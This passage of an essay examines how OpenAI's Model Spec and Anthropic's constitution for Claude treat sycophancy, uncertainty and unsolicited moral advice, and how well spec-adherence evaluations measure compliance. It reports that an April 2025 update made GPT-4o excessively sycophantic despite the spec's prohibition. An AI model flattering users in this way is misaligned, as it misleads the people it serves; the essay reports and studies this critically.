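Several of these remedies already appear in the documents that AI companies publish about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". By default, the models should be truthful and objective and should avoid sycophancy. OpenAI also promises not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity with hidden instructions, and says it aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

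Some of these defaults are firmer than others. In the February 2025 version, which the blogger Zvi outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, only an explicit instruction can override the rule against sycophancy. Expressing uncertainty is a guideline, a weaker kind of default that OpenAI says models may relax when the context suggests a user would want something else. A user who seems impatient with caveats might therefore get fewer of them, even where the doubt matters.

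The Model Spec also discourages moral advice that nobody asked for. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that dwells on the ethics of such a company breaks the rules. By the same reasoning, a seller who asks only for help with an advert for her laptop probably shouldn't get a lecture about her uncle. This respects her independence, but she may hear nothing about the promise unless she raises it.

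In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have and is used in training. Anthropic wants Claude to show good judgment where people are morally uncertain or disagree, to speak frankly, and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". According to a commentary in Lawfare, Claude is also meant to show "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, offering balanced perspectives instead of advocacy. The commentary describes this approach as an expression of Western political liberalism. On that reading, even an adviser that withholds its opinion is acting on a moral view that some of its users reject.

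Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, as *SpecEval* (2025) recounts, even though the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds "significant gaps" in the evidence on how well models follow such documents.

OpenAI has since published a broader test. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. They consider the improvement real, though some of it is because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and may have favoured those like its own, although people had checked the grading criteria against sample replies.

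These scores are weak evidence of how well a model gives moral advice. The 596 prompts cover 225 points, including whether a chatbot told to write a single haiku will refuse to write three. Most of the prompts are simple requests from everyday users, and OpenAI did not weight them by importance. Each point has fewer than three prompts on average, so a model could fail every prompt on a rule such as the one against sycophancy and barely lower its overall score.
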